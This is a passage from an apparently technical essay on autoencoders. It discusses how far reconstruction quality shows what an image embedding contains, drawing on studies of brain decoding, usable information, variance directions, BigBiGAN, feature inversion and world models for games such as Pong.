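For this reason, we can learn little about an embedding from a good rFID. *DecQ* reports an rFID of 0.61 for the SD-VAE, a version of the KL-VAE trained further on more data, and 0.69 for the autoencoder built on a frozen vision network. Their PSNRs are 26.90 and 19.13, so the second autoencoder's squared error is about six times as large. Even the quality of generated images depends heavily on the decoder. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) decoded the same 50,000 generated codes with different decoders, and the gFID fell from 27.73 to 1.92 with a decoder that could handle codes slightly different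 from those of real images.

But sharper detail isn't always invented. A weak decoder can leave real information unused, as the smallest SSDD decoder did. Iyatomi (2026), in *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement*, gives a striking example. He passed each reconstruction $y_1$ through the same frozen autoencoder again, which produced a worse picture $y_2$, and then reversed the change:

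$$\tilde{x} = y_1 + (y_1 - y_2)$$

This simple formula raised the PSNR by 3.1 decibels on average over six image datasets, which roughly halves the squared error. A network trained to make the correction raised it by 6.8 decibels. At test time, both methods used only the first reconstruction and the autoencoder, so neither had any new information about the original. Anyone judging these embeddings by their first reconstructions would have greatly underestimated how much they contained.

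Reconstructions can also become more accurate but look worse. When Iyatomi trained a similar correction on the codes of a pretrained autoencoder, PSNR rose slightly, from 18.87 to 18.99, while rFID worsened from 3.91 to 21.76.

### Pictures from brain activity

Research on brain decoding shows how easily a powerful image generator can mislead people. Volunteers look at photographs while functional MRI records their brain activity. A regression model translates the recordings into image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. The recording corresponds to the embedding. Starting around 2022, generators based on diffusion models made the pictures look far more lifelike, and the press wrote about mind-reading.

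*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examines two such methods, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both guide a diffusion model with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and both were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 brain recordings per person. Shirakawa and colleagues ran them again on that dataset, and also on Deeprecon, whose test images come from categories absent from its training images. For comparison, they included an older method that uses VGG features and no text.

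On the first dataset, the reconstructions captured the content of the photographs and, for Ozcelik and VanRullen's method, most of the layout. On Deeprecon, they still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. When volunteers had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced lifelike scenes. The older method gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so the recordings contained usable information about the images.

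The first dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its images fall into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the training and test images share these clusters. A method could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and using the generator to produce a typical image from it. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the features predicted from each recording with those of the correct test image and all 8,859 training images. With CLIP features, the correct image was the closest match in nearly 0% of cases. When they removed a whole cluster from training, the predicted features often failed to identify that cluster even once.

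The regression model itself explains part of this failure. A linear model's prediction is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training set:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\,y_i$$

If those vectors vary in only a few ways, the predictions do too, whatever the brain recording contains. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, spreading the data over more clusters let the model recognise new clusters.

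A common score had hidden the problem. In pairwise identification, a method passes if its prediction is closer to the correct image than to one other test image. Suppose there are 40 equally common categories, and a method always recognises the category but can only guess within it. Its expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{40}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{39}{40}\times 1 = 98.75\%$$

although it cannot tell one giraffe from another.

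Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled the test recordings, separately for each small volume of brain tissue, so that no recording was related to the image seen. They followed Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure of generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the true image. Some of the results were still convincing. If each picture has a 20% chance of resembling the target by luck, at least one of five will resemble it about 67% of the time. Shirakawa and colleagues show examples from this test but give no success rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select pictures this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto later reported results using three pictures chosen at random from the five.

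Finally, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true features of each image instead of features decoded from brain activity. The pictures had the right kind of content but did not closely resemble the originals, so better brain decoding could not have fixed the problem. They conclude that the two methods mostly combine classification with hallucination, though they still consider the pictures useful for illustrating decoded meaning.

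Their argument about why people were convinced also applies to autoencoders. When realistic pictures were hard to produce, a realistic one was good evidence that the method had captured what the person saw, but it is almost no evidence once a generator produces realistic pictures from almost any input.

### Telling recovered detail from invented detail

If the decoder is random, the simplest check is to decode the same embedding several times. Freckles that move from one picture to the next are invented. The average of $K$ independent decodings from an ideal sampling decoder has an expected squared error of

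$$\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)D_{\min}$$

so averaging four of them reduces the error from $2D_{\min}$ to $1.25D_{\min}$ and brings back much of the blur. The blur marks the parts of the picture that the code leaves open.

Detail that stays the same across decodings is not necessarily recovered, because a decoder may make the same wrong guess every time. Comparing the decodings with the original helps detect this. For an ideal sampling decoder, two decodings differ from each other by $2D_{\min}$ on average, as much as either differs from the original. If they agree with each other much more closely than with the original, their agreement is weak evidence of what the embedding holds. Deterministic decoders such as the KL-VAE's always return the same picture for a given embedding, so this check requires training a second decoder that samples, using the frozen embeddings.

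For a baseline, researchers can shuffle the embeddings, so that they decode a different image's embedding but select and score the result as before. Whatever part of the score remains comes from the decoder and the similarity of the images in the dataset. Iyatomi used a version of this test on his trained correction of the codes. When he supplied the changes that another image had undergone in repeated reconstruction, quality fell severely on all six datasets, so the correction depended on information about the particular image.

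The same idea works for part of a code. In *DA-VAE*, replacing the detail part with random noise worsened the rFID from 0.47 to 8.25 and the PSNR from 28.53 to 23.67. Both figures are worse than when the detail part is set to zero, so the decoder clearly responds to what the detail part contains. But random noise may be unlike any detail code seen in training, which could explain some of the damage. Swapping the detail parts between the codes of two real images would be a fairer test.

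Inputs unlike the training data make guessing harder. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing which model generated an image, relies on VAEs reproducing familiar kinds of image almost unchanged but pulling others towards what they have learned. The geometric shapes in the brain-decoding study showed the same tendency. When reconstruction fails on such inputs, the encoder may have lost the detail or the decoder may have replaced it with something more familiar, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

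A correct reconstruction is easier to interpret. If a photograph contains a sign with six random letters and the reconstruction spells them correctly, the embedding almost certainly recorded them, because a guess would have about a 1 in 309 million chance of being right. If the reconstruction shows six crisp but wrong letters, the decoder invented at least some of them.

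## Can an embedding reconstruct well and still be of little use?

An embedding may preserve every letter on a sign and still be useless to a program that has to read the sign from it. Suppose an encoder encrypts a photograph's pixel values and the decoder decrypts them. Every reconstruction is perfect, for new photographs as well as training images, but a linear classifier trained on the encrypted values will do no better than guessing.

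The argument also applies to short embeddings. If we scramble the 64 numbers in a good VAE's embedding and add an unscrambling step to its decoder, the reconstructions stay the same. If the scrambling also maps the prior onto itself, the rate and the ELBO stay the same too. We could then distinguish the two models only by testing the embedding itself.

### Encoders that lose nothing

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) built encoders of this kind for the top halves of MNIST digits. Their network is invertible by design, so its output always determines the 392 input pixels exactly. A linear classifier on the raw pixels recognised about 85% of the digits, and small non-linear networks reached about 94%.

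The encoders in these runs were all of the same kind, and all kept all the information in the image. One was trained to make a linear classifier's task as hard as possible, and a new linear classifier trained on its embeddings did significantly worse than one trained on raw pixels. Others were trained so that the embedding of a digit's top half was easy to match with that of its bottom half, and linear classifiers trained on their embeddings did better than on raw pixels.

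A more familiar example is a PNG file, which stores an image without loss. A linear classifier would probably do worse on the file's bits than on the image's pixels.

Losing information can even help. Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each digit and switched to a network that could become non-invertible. During training, the network strongly weakened part of the noise, which made it increasingly hard to invert, while the linear classifier's accuracy rose.

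### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an embedding $z$ and returns a probability distribution for a target $y$, such as a class label. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach:

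$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best prediction that ignores the embedding:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|Z)$$

This quantity is the ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and the amount of information a linear probe can extract if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers.

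In the earlier embedding, the two coordinates have the same sign exactly when the person wears glasses. If each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, enough to determine whether the person wears glasses. But a linear classifier can do no better than predict 50% every time, so its usable information is zero. If the encoder also outputs the product of the two coordinates, a linear classifier can always be right, and the usable information rises to 0.69 nats.

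The two coordinates already determined the product, so it added no new information. By the data processing inequality, no computation on an embedding can raise its mutual information with anything else. Computation can raise usable information, and Xu and colleagues argue that this makes usable information the better measure for machine learning. In their example, encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the decrypted text, but almost no usable information for a program that processes ordinary language.

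When the target is a set of numbers, the permitted predictors are linear, and the loss is squared error, usable information equals the target's total variance times $R^2$, the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. Researchers often report $R^2$ for linear probes.

The reconstruction term of the ELBO fits the same definition, with the image as the target and the decoders that the network can represent as the permitted predictors. Low distortion shows that such a decoder can predict the pixels from the embedding. A linear probe has a different target, such as a label, and permits only linear predictors. For the encrypted embedding, the information usable by the decoder is as high as it can be, while the information usable by the probe is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an embedding can have high mutual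 information with a label but encode it in such a non-linear form that a restricted predictor can use little of that information.

A shortage of training examples can have the same effect as a simple reader. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct data with many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches that label. With ten large features and a tiny one of size 0.01, leaving out the tiny feature adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, about 0.001% of the total variance, so an autoencoder with room for ten numbers would drop it.

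The ten remaining numbers still determine the label, but Prach and Lampert choose the number of large features so that the possible combinations outnumber the training examples by at least 64 to 1. A classifier can memorise the label for at most one combination in 64 and must guess the rest, so its average accuracy over all possible rules stays below 51%. A linear classifier given the tiny feature could be right every time.

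An embedding may also use its capacity on content that has no structure to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the structure that a model with limited computing power can learn from what looks random to it. Animal photographs with randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy, but a model learns nothing complex from them. An autoencoder could reconstruct them accurately only by storing a great deal of information, almost all of it useless for any other task.

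### Where photographs keep the information about their class

In Prach and Lampert's construction, the most useful feature contributes almost nothing to the squared error. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that ordinary photographs have a similar problem. They ran principal component analysis on the pixels of each dataset, kept only the high-variance or only the low-variance directions of every image, and trained a small convolutional network, ResNet9, to classify the filtered images.

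On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network reached 45% accuracy with the high-variance directions that account for 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% with the low-variance directions that account for 20%. A linear autoencoder trained with squared error keeps the high-variance directions first, so it would favour the directions that were less useful for classification.

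The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the sets overlap. If we rank the directions from most to least variance, the first set covers the first 90% of the variance and the second covers the last 20%, so both include the part from 80% to 90%. Replacing the first 80% of the variance with the last 10% therefore raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

The low-variance set probably also contains more directions. TinyImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels, and in the rough calculation given earlier for that size, the last fifth of the power took up three quarters of the wave patterns, while the first 90% would take up only about half. So a single low-variance direction isn't necessarily more informative about the class than a single high-variance one. This doesn't justify reconstruction for a short code, which has room for only a few directions and will keep those with the most variance.

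Balestriero and LeCun also derive a theory for linear networks. An encoder $A$ computes an embedding that serves both a classifier $W$ and a decoder $B$, and training minimises

$$\|WAX - Y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|BAX - X\|^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the images and those of $Y$ their labels. When λ is zero, the solution is ordinary linear regression on the labels. As λ grows, the encoder approaches principal component analysis. The two aims agree fully only if the directions that matter most for the labels are also those with the most variance.

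To measure partial agreement, they calculated how well a linear classifier could fit the labels of seven datasets from the $k$ highest-variance directions. For images without backgrounds, the agreement was already high when $k$ was 20% of the number of pixel values. It was lower for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but only ten classes. For TinyImageNet it grew only in proportion to $k$, so full agreement required a code as long as the image. The ResNet9 experiments followed the same pattern, with the low-variance directions giving better accuracy except on the datasets without backgrounds.

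Prach and Lampert give independent support for this. They projected CIFAR-10 photographs onto directions that hold only a tiny share of the variance and still obtained high classification accuracy. But such a classifier is fragile, because a change too small to matter to a person can completely alter an image's components along those directions. People recognise objects reliably despite small changes, so they probably don't depend on the same cues. The low-variance directions may help a classifier score well on a test set without being what anyone would want an embedding to capture.

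### Handwriting reverses the result

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) repeated the filtering experiment in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, using lines of handwriting from six collections in five languages. The network had to transcribe the text. It soon came close to its performance on the full images when they were filtered to high-variance directions, but low-variance directions with the same share of the variance left the images illegible and the network's error near the maximum.

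A line of handwriting is mostly ink on a plain background, so images of handwriting differ mostly in the strokes, which are what a transcription depends on. In a photograph of a bird, much of the variance comes from the sky and the lighting rather than the bird.

If this explanation is right, training to rebuild pixels should work well for handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza trained the same encoder architecture in six ways on the same real handwriting, froze each encoder, and trained a small recurrent network to transcribe from its embeddings. The share of wrong characters averaged 5.5% for a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. It averaged 14.7% for I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden regions instead of their pixels, and 19.2% for MoCo-v3, which learns to match the embeddings of two altered versions of an image. Within each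 method, encoders whose embeddings agreed more closely with the high-variance directions also had fewer transcription errors.

Nobody had adapted I-JEPA to handwriting before, so better tuning might narrow its gap. Even so, squared error seems to be a good guide to useful content only when that content causes most of the pixel variation, as it does in handwriting.

### What training leaves until last

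A code long enough to hold every direction could still lack the useful ones if training stops early. Balestriero and LeCun compared the variance of reconstructions and originals along each direction while training several non-linear autoencoders. The high-variance directions appeared first, and the low-variance ones emerged exponentially more slowly.

In linear regression trained with small gradient steps, the error along a direction with variance $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t is the training time in suitable units. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore needs a hundred times as long to reach the same relative accuracy. By then the reconstructions have long looked good, and someone judging them by eye would have no reason to keep training. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this difference in learning speed is why classifiers built on reconstruction-trained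 encoders keep improving long after the pictures look finished.

Their next experiment held reconstruction quality nearly constant. They trained pairs of autoencoders with the same architecture and settings on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also learned to predict the class through a linear classifier attached to its embedding. The two had practically the same reconstruction loss on both training and test images, and their reconstructions looked alike. But classification accuracy from the embeddings ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The gap appeared with both linear and non-linear probes, so the added training didn't only make the same information easier to extract linearly.

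An encoder can gain or lose a whole class label without a noticeable change in its reconstruction loss, because the label contains so little information by comparison. A label with ten equally common classes contains 2.3 nats, while halving the squared error of the CelebA-HQ portraits changed the distortion by about 4,260 nats.

However, the better model in each pair was trained with labels. The experiment shows that equally good reconstructions can come with very different embeddings, and that the useful information was compatible with good reconstruction. It doesn't show how much embeddings vary when every model learns from reconstruction alone.

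Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a perfect reconstruction must capture both the high-variance and the low-variance directions, and that a large enough code can hold both. Their case against reconstruction is therefore strongest when the code is short relative to the images' complexity, or when training stops before the fine detail is right. If the code is long and the reconstructions are nearly perfect, the useful information is probably present, and the remaining question is whether a simple model can extract it.

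### Why hiding patches can help and adding noise cannot

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct original images from damaged ones can change what it learns. Balestriero and LeCun worked out the effect of two kinds of damage in linear networks.

The first is independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every pixel. The amount by which a direction with variance $\lambda$ can then reduce the squared error is

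$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

For the variances of 10, 2 and 0.5 used earlier, a noise variance of 1 gives 9.1, 1.3 and 0.17. The order stays the same for any amount of noise because the formula always increases with $\lambda$. A code of a given length therefore keeps the same directions, and the best linear classifier on it makes the same predictions, whatever the labels are. A non-linear network could respond to the noise differently.

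The second kind of damage, masking, hides whole patches of the image and can change the order. Suppose one feature appears in a single patch and has a variance of 1.5, while another appears identically in two patches and has a total variance of 1. Without masking, a code with room for one number keeps the first feature. If masking hides each patch with a probability of 75%, the first feature is available only a quarter of the time, so keeping it reduces the error by $0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.375$. The second feature is available if either of its patches is visible, and it helps to rebuild both. The same calculation gives a reduction of 0.4, so the code now keeps the second feature.

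Masking thus favours features that extend over several patches. That helps if the labels depend on such features, for example an animal's shape, and can hurt if they don't. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking made reconstruction better aligned with classification on CIFAR-100, especially for short codes. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where the two were already well aligned, masking made the alignment worse unless the hidden patches were single pixels. The best patch size also differed between datasets, so it is hard to choose without knowing the task.

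### A better likelihood with a worse code

The experiments so far mostly concern squared error. In *Dueling Decoders*, Seybold, Fertig and colleagues (2019) asked whether a VAE's distortion, rate and ELBO indicate how well its code identifies the class of an image. They combined one encoder architecture with different decoders. One decoder predicted each pixel from the code independently of the other pixels, and another was an autoregressive PixelCNN. In a third arrangement, both decoders shared a code during training, and they removed the independent one afterwards.

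For each arrangement they selected the model with the most informative code among those with a rate below 10 nats. The results for MNIST digits in pure black and white, averaged over three runs, were:

| Decoder | Distortion (nats) | Rate (nats) | Digit identified from code | Digit identified from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 123.4 | 7.0 | 82% | 81% |
| PixelCNN | 52.6 | 8.0 | 58% | 47% |
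| PixelCNN trained with both | 48.4 | 7.9 | 92% | 88% |

The classifier, a small non-linear network, did far better on the independent decoder's codes than on the plain PixelCNN's, although the PixelCNN's distortion was 71 nats lower. The rates don't explain the difference either. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 2.3 nats, so each code had room for the digit, but the plain PixelCNN's code used much of its capacity for style or noise.

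The plain PixelCNN could model the strokes with little help from the code. The independent decoder needed the code to describe the digit's overall shape, so training with both put that shape into the shared code. The results depended heavily on what the second decoder had to predict. When it predicted only how many pixels had each brightness, 50% of the digits could be identified from the codes, no better than without a second decoder. This rose to 91% when it predicted changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

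The ranking was different on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. There, 78% of the items could be identified from the plain PixelCNN's codes, compared with 71% from the independent decoder's codes and 72% from codes trained with both decoders. High distortion therefore doesn't show that a code is useful. Seybold and colleagues conclude only that distortion, rate and ELBO are all poor guides to how meaningful a code is.

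They found that, on these small images, checking what a reconstruction depicts was far more informative about the code than measuring how closely its pixels matched the original. They trained a separate classifier on real images and used it to check whether each reconstruction still showed the right digit or item of clothing. Across their models, this accuracy closely followed the accuracy of predicting the class from the code. The squared correlation on every dataset was at least 0.93 when a non-linear network made the prediction and at least 0.80 when a linear classifier did. Reconstructions that show the right class more often than chance must get that information from the code.

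### A hidden factor that the lower loss misses

Trained networks are hard to analyse exactly, so it can be unclear why a lower loss comes with a worse embedding. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) devised data for which they could calculate the answer. Each data point is a long list of noisy numbers with two hidden factors, each acting along its own direction. In their main example, the first factor is a standard Gaussian number. The second is positive when the first is far from zero and negative when it is close to zero, and each happens half the time.

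The two factors depend on each other, but their correlation is zero, because a positive second factor occurs equally often with large positive and large negative values of the first. Conde Mendes and colleagues also rescale the data so that the variance along the second direction is 1, the same as for pure noise. The variance along the first direction is 2. Principal component analysis, which uses only variances and correlations, can find the first direction but cannot distinguish the second from noise.

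The data do contain the second factor. Along its direction, the points form two clusters centred at about −0.82 and 0.82, each with a standard deviation of 0.58.

Their autoencoder has a single number as its code and uses the same weights $w$ for encoding and decoding:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the data and $\sigma$ is a fixed function, not a standard deviation. If $\sigma$ returns its input unchanged, the autoencoder is linear, and training aligns $w$ with the first direction alone. The paper's test task is to predict the sign of a data point's component along the second direction, using only the sign of $w\cdot x$. The linear autoencoder performs at chance on this task.

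With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the autoencoder learns both directions, and classification improves well beyond chance. For weights of the standard length, it can reproduce $w\cdot x$ only when this is positive, so it reconstructs better when the large values of $w\cdot x$ are mostly positive. Values along the first direction alone are symmetrical around zero. Tilting $w$ towards the second direction makes the large values more often positive, because extreme values of the first factor occur together with positive values of the second.

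The ReLU autoencoder nevertheless has a higher reconstruction loss on both training and test data. This is partly because every output lies on a line along $w$, and the linear autoencoder already returns the closest point on that line to $x$, its projection, so no choice of $\sigma$ can do better. The loss was also misleading between two non-linear models. ReLU had a higher test loss than ELU, a smoother version of the same function, yet classified better when there was enough data.

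Non-linearity alone isn't enough. Because tanh treats positive and negative values symmetrically, it cannot exploit this lopsidedness and misses the second factor. For a different kind of dependence between the factors, the theory predicts that tanh succeeds and ReLU fails. The non-linear autoencoders also needed more data than the linear one to find even the first factor.

A short calculation shows that the linear code retains a little information about the second factor. With plenty of data, its single number is a noisy copy of the first factor, and values far from zero suggest that the second is positive. A reader that used only the number's size would correctly predict whether the second factor is positive about 61% of the time, while a linear reader would stay at 50%. So even here the reader is partly responsible for the failure, though most of the information about the second factor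 is missing from the code.

Making the linear code longer would hardly help, because all directions after the first have the same variance and further coordinates would be chosen by chance. For data of length 2,000, as in the simulations, a code would need about 1,000 numbers to retain half of the variance along the second direction. Conde Mendes and colleagues note that their results cover only autoencoders with one hidden unit and a particular kind of dependence.

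### When the signal is in components five to eight

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, studied a case in which a longer code does help. They simulated a four-number signal that oscillates smoothly and a four-number distractor that drifts randomly. The models receive 20 measurements, each a mixture of the signal and the distractor plus a little noise, and compress them into four numbers. A linear probe then tries to recover the signal from those four numbers.

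The probe's $R^2$ was high for a VAE when the distractor was weak, but fell to about zero as the distractor grew stronger. It stayed high throughout for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the next moment's embedding from the current one, without reconstructing the measurements.

Potapov and colleagues were suspicious because the VAE's score was so low. Four random mixtures of the measurements, with no training, did better. Random mixtures contain some signal and some distractor, whereas the VAE had selected the distractor, which by then caused most of the variance. The comparison was also unequal, because only the JEPA had learned from the order of events. When they also trained the VAE to predict the next measurements, its score stayed between about 0.1 and 0.2 instead of falling to zero.

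In a principal component analysis, the first four components behaved much like the VAE's code and lost the signal as the distractor grew. Components five to eight then contained the signal, and a probe on these four scored higher than one on the JEPA's embedding. The code was too short for both the signal and the distractor, and minimizing squared error filled it with whichever varied more. Reconstruction had not destroyed the signal or mixed it inseparably with the distractor, so a probe on all eight components could have used the last four and ignored the rest.

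It is hard to know which components to keep without knowing the signal in advance. Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder with a longer code and a decoder that uses all of it. A trainable gate selects four of the code's numbers, and a second network predicts their next values. Reconstruction makes the code represent everything that varies strongly, and prediction picks out the part that changes in a regular way. This model matched or beat the JEPA across the noise levels, but it had a problem when the distractor was absent, because a value that is always zero is perfectly predictable.

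The system is linear and tiny, and its designers decided which part was the signal. The selection also depends on the signal being easier to predict than the distractor. In this system, the distractor keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, and then fresh noise is added. If the distractor had changed more slowly and regularly, both the gate and the JEPA might well have selected the wrong four numbers.

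## When does a poor reconstruction mean that something useful is missing?

If a reconstructed face is missing its freckles, the embedding may still encode them, and even if it doesn't, detecting smiles doesn't require them. A poor reconstruction is therefore a sign of a poor embedding only when the embedding lacks a detail the task requires.

### A different dog in the same pose

*Large Scale Adversarial Representation Learning* (Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) adds an encoder to a large GAN to make a model called BigBiGAN. Its discriminator learns to distinguish real images, paired with the codes the encoder computes for them, from generated images, paired with the random codes they were made from. The encoder and generator learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. If they succeeded perfectly and were both deterministic, each would invert the other, and the generator would reconstruct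 every photograph exactly from its code. But training never computes a reconstruction, so it doesn't directly penalise wrong pixels.

The generator often reconstructs a dog photograph as a different dog of a similar breed, in a similar pose and facing the same way. The squared error can be high because the fur, outline and background all differ in detail. Yet a linear probe on the encoder's features correctly classified 61.3% of the test photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In 2019 that was level with the best unsupervised method, at 61.0%, and ahead of the 55.4% that a similar network had reached by learning to recognise rotated images.

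However, the probe and the generator had different inputs. The probe used the output of a layer inside the encoder, and further layers compressed that output into the generator's code of 120 numbers. Some of the information the probe used may never have reached the generator.

Donahue and Simonyan also tried a generator with a third of the usual capacity, in a smaller version of the model. When its encoder was at its best, the gFID was 247, compared with 31 for the standard generator, but the probe's accuracy was only slightly lower, at 43.6% compared with 48.1%. By then, image quality was almost useless for judging how much the encoder had learned. The gFID had been about 61 earlier in training, so the encoder may have learned mostly while the images were better.

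### Pictures from a classifier's features

Researchers can also train a decoder on the features of a frozen encoder that never had one. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, using AlexNet, which had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained their decoders with squared error, so the ideal output was the conditional mean of the image given its features, and they used the amount of blur to gauge how much of the image the features leave undetermined.

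The decoder could recover a photograph's colours and the rough positions of large objects even from AlexNet's last layer, which contains one score for each class. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple's hue to green or blue, the decoder could still recover the new colour from these scores. Most of this information was in the small scores of the classes outside the top five.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had started from the same kind of features but searched for an image whose features matched them, with a penalty on unnatural images. Their pictures were sharper, but those from the higher layers had completely lost the colours and positions. Anyone who relied on these pictures would have concluded that AlexNet discards both.

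The decoder's contribution to poor reconstructions is easiest to measure with HOG, an older, hand-designed description of edge directions in small cells of an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox divided the distance between each reconstruction and its original by the average distance between two test images. Two earlier methods scored 0.61 and 0.63, and their new decoder scored 0.24. A decoder that always returned the average image would score roughly $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, since a random image has twice the squared error of the average. By this measure, the earlier methods had done only slightly better than a decoder with no information about the image. Part of the improvement came from guessing colours, which HOG does not contain. The new decoder had learned, for example, that grass is usually green.

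Sometimes a reconstruction is poor because the features have lost detail. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction, the errors from the higher layers fell sharply. They took the drop as an estimate of how much image information the classification training had discarded, although a better decoder for the frozen features might have made it smaller. AlexNet classified photographs without this information, so its loss is only weak evidence against using the features for classification.

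### Checking the decoder with the encoder

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the smoothness of these pictures to averaging over all possible originals. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021), Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent avoided this averaging by training diffusion decoders on the frozen features of several self-supervised networks. They generated several pictures from each embedding to see which details stayed the same.

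The size and pose of an animal, the colours of the background and whether the photograph was greyscale all carried over into the pictures. Many researchers had assumed that the embeddings lacked such details, because these networks had learned to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph.

Self-supervised training of this kind usually adds a few extra layers, called the projector, which researchers discard afterwards. Pictures decoded from the projector's output varied much more than pictures decoded from the layer before it. The embedding with the less faithful pictures was also less useful. For the four methods that Bordes and colleagues compared, linear probes reached 61% to 65% accuracy on ImageNet using the projector's output and 69% to 75% using the layer before it. But the pictures also varied a good deal for a network trained with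 class labels, which tends to drop backgrounds and other details that don't help predict the class.

Bordes and colleagues then ran the pictures back through the encoder. If a picture gets almost the same embedding as the original photograph, the embedding doesn't record the visible differences between the two. If it gets a quite different embedding, the decoder has failed to use information it received. For three of the self-supervised networks, the original photograph was almost always the closest match to the new embedding, with an average rank of 1.00 or 1.01. For the label-trained network the average rank was 5.65, so the decoder may have caused some of the variation in its pictures. The check is coarse, because even a small difference between two embeddings can encode a detail that matters.

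### A ball of four pixels

A small detail can be essential even if leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. Suppose a video game's frame has 84 by 84 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and contains a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background. The ball covers 0.06% of the frame, but the game is unplayable without it. Leaving it out adds 4 to the summed squared error, about as much as brightening the whole frame by 6 of 255 grey levels, which no player would notice.

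A VAE with a decoder variance of 1 has a lower loss if it leaves out the ball. The ball can be in $83^2 = 6{,}889$ places. If all are equally likely, specifying the exact place takes 8.8 nats of rate, while drawing the ball correctly improves the reconstruction term by at most $4/2 = 2$ nats. Including the ball lowers the loss only if the variance is below about 0.23. At a variance of 0.01, drawing it correctly improves the reconstruction term by up to 200 nats, so a code with enough room would include it.

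Knowing the ball's position only roughly barely reduces the reconstruction error. Narrowing it down to a block of 10 by 10 places takes about half of the 8.8 nats, but the ball's squared error falls by less than 4%, because the best picture is still a faint smear. Training therefore gives the encoder little reward for locating the ball until it can do so almost exactly.

Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in *World Models* (2018), with agents that learn to play games. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions, and theirs used embeddings from a VAE. The VAE reproduced irrelevant brick patterns on the walls of a Doom level but failed to reproduce task-relevant tiles on the road in a car-racing game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), adds that unsupervised learning has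 no information about what a task will need. Training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards might help, but the embedding might be less reusable for other tasks.

Later models have lost small objects too. In *Drama* (2024), a small world model often left the ball out of its predicted Breakout frames, and its agent played badly. A larger version kept the ball in most frames and played better, although it may have had other advantages. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a similar failure in Cosmos, a video model whose reconstructions lost a small ball after a few frames while the ball was still visible in the input. The suggested cause is that the model's video encoder fails to retain small objects, but this is speculative, and the test video was unlike the model's training data.

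### Good players with bad models of Pong

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether missing balls harm learning in Pong, a table-tennis video game. They trained five agents with different kinds of world model, then froze each model and let a separate policy play inside it for up to 512 steps. In these simulated games, balls vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddles. New policies that learned entirely inside the frozen models did far worse in the real game than the original agents.

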